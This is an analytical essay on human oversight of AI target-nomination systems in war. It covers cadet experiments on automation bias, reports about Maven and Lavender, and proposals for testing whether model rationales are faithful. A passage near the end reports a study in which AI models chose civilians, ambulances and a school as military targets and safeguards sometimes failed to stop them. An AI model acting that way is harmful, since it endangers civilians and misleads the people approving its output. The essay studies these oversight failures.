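Kahn and colleagues did include wrong advice in their test. They surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. They restricted the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

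Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They then saw the answer given by an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their own. The advice came without a rationale but with a reliability label, which described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested.

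The main comparison covers only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer themselves. Cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and a few other differences.

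Both groups also reportedly rejected right advice in about 45% of the trials. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion by counting many people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who kept it. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice. About half of them, or 258, should then have contained right advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections. If those were all real rejections, cadets rejected right advice 89% of the time, which is unlikely on a task where they had got 77% of the practice aircraft right without help.

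A rough correction gives a different picture. Suppose the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time in these rounds too. Right advice would then have contradicted about 59 answers, and cadets followed it 29 times, or roughly half the time. Wrong advice would have contradicted about 199 answers, and they followed it 20 times, or 10%. (The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true accuracy was probably lower and both percentages are only approximate.)

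On this estimate, the cadets followed right advice about five times as readily as wrong advice. They could do this because the aircraft was on the screen, which let them check the advice against something the adviser hadn't written. This is good evidence that people can judge correctness when they have independent information, but it doesn't show whether they could do so from a well-written paragraph alone.

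Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, whereas the label made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues had randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was just as likely to be wrong as the other one. They see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. But the cadets were relying on a claim about testing that they couldn't check, as is an approver who relies on a reliability figure on a screen.

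The study can't show that military education caused the difference between the groups. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were already much better at the task during practice, with 77% accuracy against 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people can keep their first answer out of confidence in themselves as well as distrust of the machine.

### Australian cadets and a simulated gun

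In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used a more realistic task. 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy watched filmed scenes and controlled the crosshair of a remote weapon with a mouse. In each scene, an unknown person carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, approached friendly soldiers. The trainees' orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

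Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels that imitated object-recognition software, and others had no labels. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees made the right decision.

What the person carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, trainees did far worse when the person held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees who saw the higher-resolution clips made the right decision about 93% of the time with the rifle and about 29% with the camera. That would mean they shot someone who posed no threat in most of the camera cases. A correct label could have helped a lot, but the experiment found no sign that it did.

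But with 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some trainees to ignore the labels altogether. Another explanation they offer is that people prefer what they can see for themselves.

That preference would serve an approver badly when the decisive fact is out of sight. The trainees could at least look at the hands of the person in the clip. An approver looking at satellite imagery of the warehouse can see a roof and some trucks, but what matters is under the roof. Direct perception therefore protects the approver much less, because they have less visual evidence to weigh against the text on the screen.

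None of the three experiments tested whether people can tell a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one. In two, the advice contained no reasons, and in the third, the added information seems to have been source data.

### Reports of hurried approval

Accounts from people who have used such systems in war describe much less scepticism. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, discusses her book about the Pentagon project behind Maven in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call.

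Manson also says that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added, and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target isn't the same as approving a strike on it, but if people reviewed all 5,000 for 20 seconds each, the work would take one person 28 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take 833 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts.

Israel's Lavender system is the most disputed case. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises the investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, which relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The sources also described an internal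 assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong. Nobody has independently audited that figure, but if both numbers were right, the list would have contained about 3,700 mistakes.

The Israeli military disputes this description. It calls Lavender a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that a person's presence in it doesn't make an attack lawful. It said that analysts using Habsora, a related system for finding buildings and other objects, must investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval. In 2026, responding to a documentary, it again said that people make the targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

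Kahn and colleagues offer a third version in a footnote that cites the Washington Post. They think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept. This would shift responsibility from hurried operators to the people who set the rules.

The disagreement matters because an order may tell analysts to investigate independently even when there are too many targets for them to do so. Neither the order nor an officer's testimony shows how often analysts actually investigated. Critics such as Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argue that the approvals served to make mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. A file of plausible rationales would strengthen that appearance, whether or not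 anyone had looked into the cases.

### Why the surveys and the field reports may differ

Part of the gap probably comes from how often the advice is wrong. In the West Point experiment, the AI was wrong about half the time, so attentive participants had reason to stay alert. When a system is right 90% or 95% of the time, trusting it usually turns out to be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An approver could therefore find it harder to catch the remaining mistakes of a more accurate model.

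Experience works in the same direction. The artillery targeter in Manson's account was a sceptic at first, and a 12-minute survey would have recorded him as one. None of the three experiments followed people for weeks, through hundreds of nominations that mostly turned out well or whose results they never learned.

Participants in an experiment also have no commander waiting for targets. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* relays testimonies, collected by Haaretz, about reservists with no intelligence background joining the search for minor targets and about rules that had become far looser after October 2023. The NZ Herald carried a similar report on the number of civilian deaths the military would accept. It was one for a high-level militant in 2014, according to a former legal adviser, and about 15 for a low-level militant in the Gaza war, according to soldiers' testimonies collected by an Israeli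 human rights group. The military says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. But if rules like these were in force, the people applying them could have doubted a nomination and still approved it, because their superiors had already decided how much doubt was acceptable.

The field reports also have weaknesses. People who talk to journalists often do so because something troubled them, and officers who checked each target carefully have less to tell. The reports also don't give the number of nominations approvers rejected, or show whether the ones they accepted in seconds were wrong more often than the rest. Quick acceptance isn't necessarily automation bias, since someone with good grounds to trust a system may reasonably spend little time on an easy case.

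Outsiders may not agree on which failure occurred. Wood uses the USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 to illustrate, among other things, overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues use it as an example of algorithm aversion because, in their account, the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. Analysts still disagree about this one decision, so anonymous testimony won't settle what happened across thousands of approvals in Gaza or Iran.

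The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. People seem to question a machine's advice when it is new to them, often wrong and easy to check against a picture. They may stop questioning it when it is familiar and usually right, and when checking it would hold up a queue. Target approval is more like the second situation.

### What testers can judge beforehand

Witnesses at the congressional hearing that Military Times covered in September said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Summers, who shares that worry, thinks Western militaries can't keep their present model of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human. One way to start is to reassign every question that someone else can answer earlier and better than the approver.

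Faithfulness is the clearest candidate for testers to judge instead of the approver. Unlike the approver, testers have many files, can run the model repeatedly and face no deadline. They can measure how often the model's rationales name the input that decided the nomination, and find the kinds of file where the rationales tend to omit it. If the results are poor, the force can leave the rationales off the screen. In the invented example, a convincing rationale raises confidence by only half a percentage point and takes time the approver could spend on a photograph.

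Testers can also find gross failures before anyone depends on the system. In November 2026 the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported on a study by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, in which models chose civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran as military targets, and the safeguards didn't always prevent it. Finding such a failure requires scenarios with known answers, but no explanation from the model. The result doesn't show how a system with other safeguards and human analysts would perform, but a commander should know about results like this before the first nomination arrives.

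Testers could also replace the invented percentages with real ones. They could take old nominations whose outcome is known, show experienced officers only the rationales and record which ones convince them, then run the independent check on the same cases. A few dozen wrong nominations would be enough to show the difference between a check that passes 30% of them and a rationale that convinces officers in 90% of them. Showing that rationales convince officers more often when the nomination is right (95%) than when it is wrong (90%) would take more than 400 cases of each kind by the usual statistical standards. Few armed forces will have 400 confirmed mistakes, so most may never learn whether a convincing rationale is any evidence that a nomination is right.

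| Question | Who can answer it | When | What the approver receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's rationales usually name what decided its nominations? | Testers | Before deployment and after every change to the model | Rationales, if they pass; otherwise none |
| How often are nominations of this kind wrong? | Testers | Before deployment, then from confirmed outcomes | An error rate for similar files |
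| Did the old label decide this nomination? | Software that reruns the model without the label | Before the file reaches the approver | A note that the nomination disappears without that entry |
| Is the label still true? | An analyst with a separate source | For every nomination that depends on it | A recent, dated observation of the site |
| Who is in the building now, and may and should the force strike it? | The approver, with legal and policy advice | Immediately before the decision | The question itself |

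The rerun in the third row needs no judgement from the approver and gives the fact about the model's reasons that would have mattered most in the warehouse case. Testers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of entry the software removes from every file.

Nobody can answer the last two questions in advance, because a test finished in June can't show that a wholesaler moved into a building in July. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

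The drawback of dividing the work this way is that the approver has to trust the testers. The cadets' response to the reliability label shows how readily people might do so. The label "extensively tested" is nearly useless because it leaves out the kinds of file tested, the date of the test and the error rate. A more useful label would give the test date and a specific result, such as "30% of nominations based on entries more than five years old were wrong." It should also lapse when the developer updates the model, because the new version may fail on different files.

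The approver also needs permission to hold off when a question goes unanswered. If nobody has looked at the warehouse since the database entry was made, no rationale can make up for that, and the approver must either wait for someone to look or approve the strike without knowing what the warehouse holds now. A commander who wants approvers to wait in such cases has to say so beforehand and accept that this will delay strikes on some real munitions stores.
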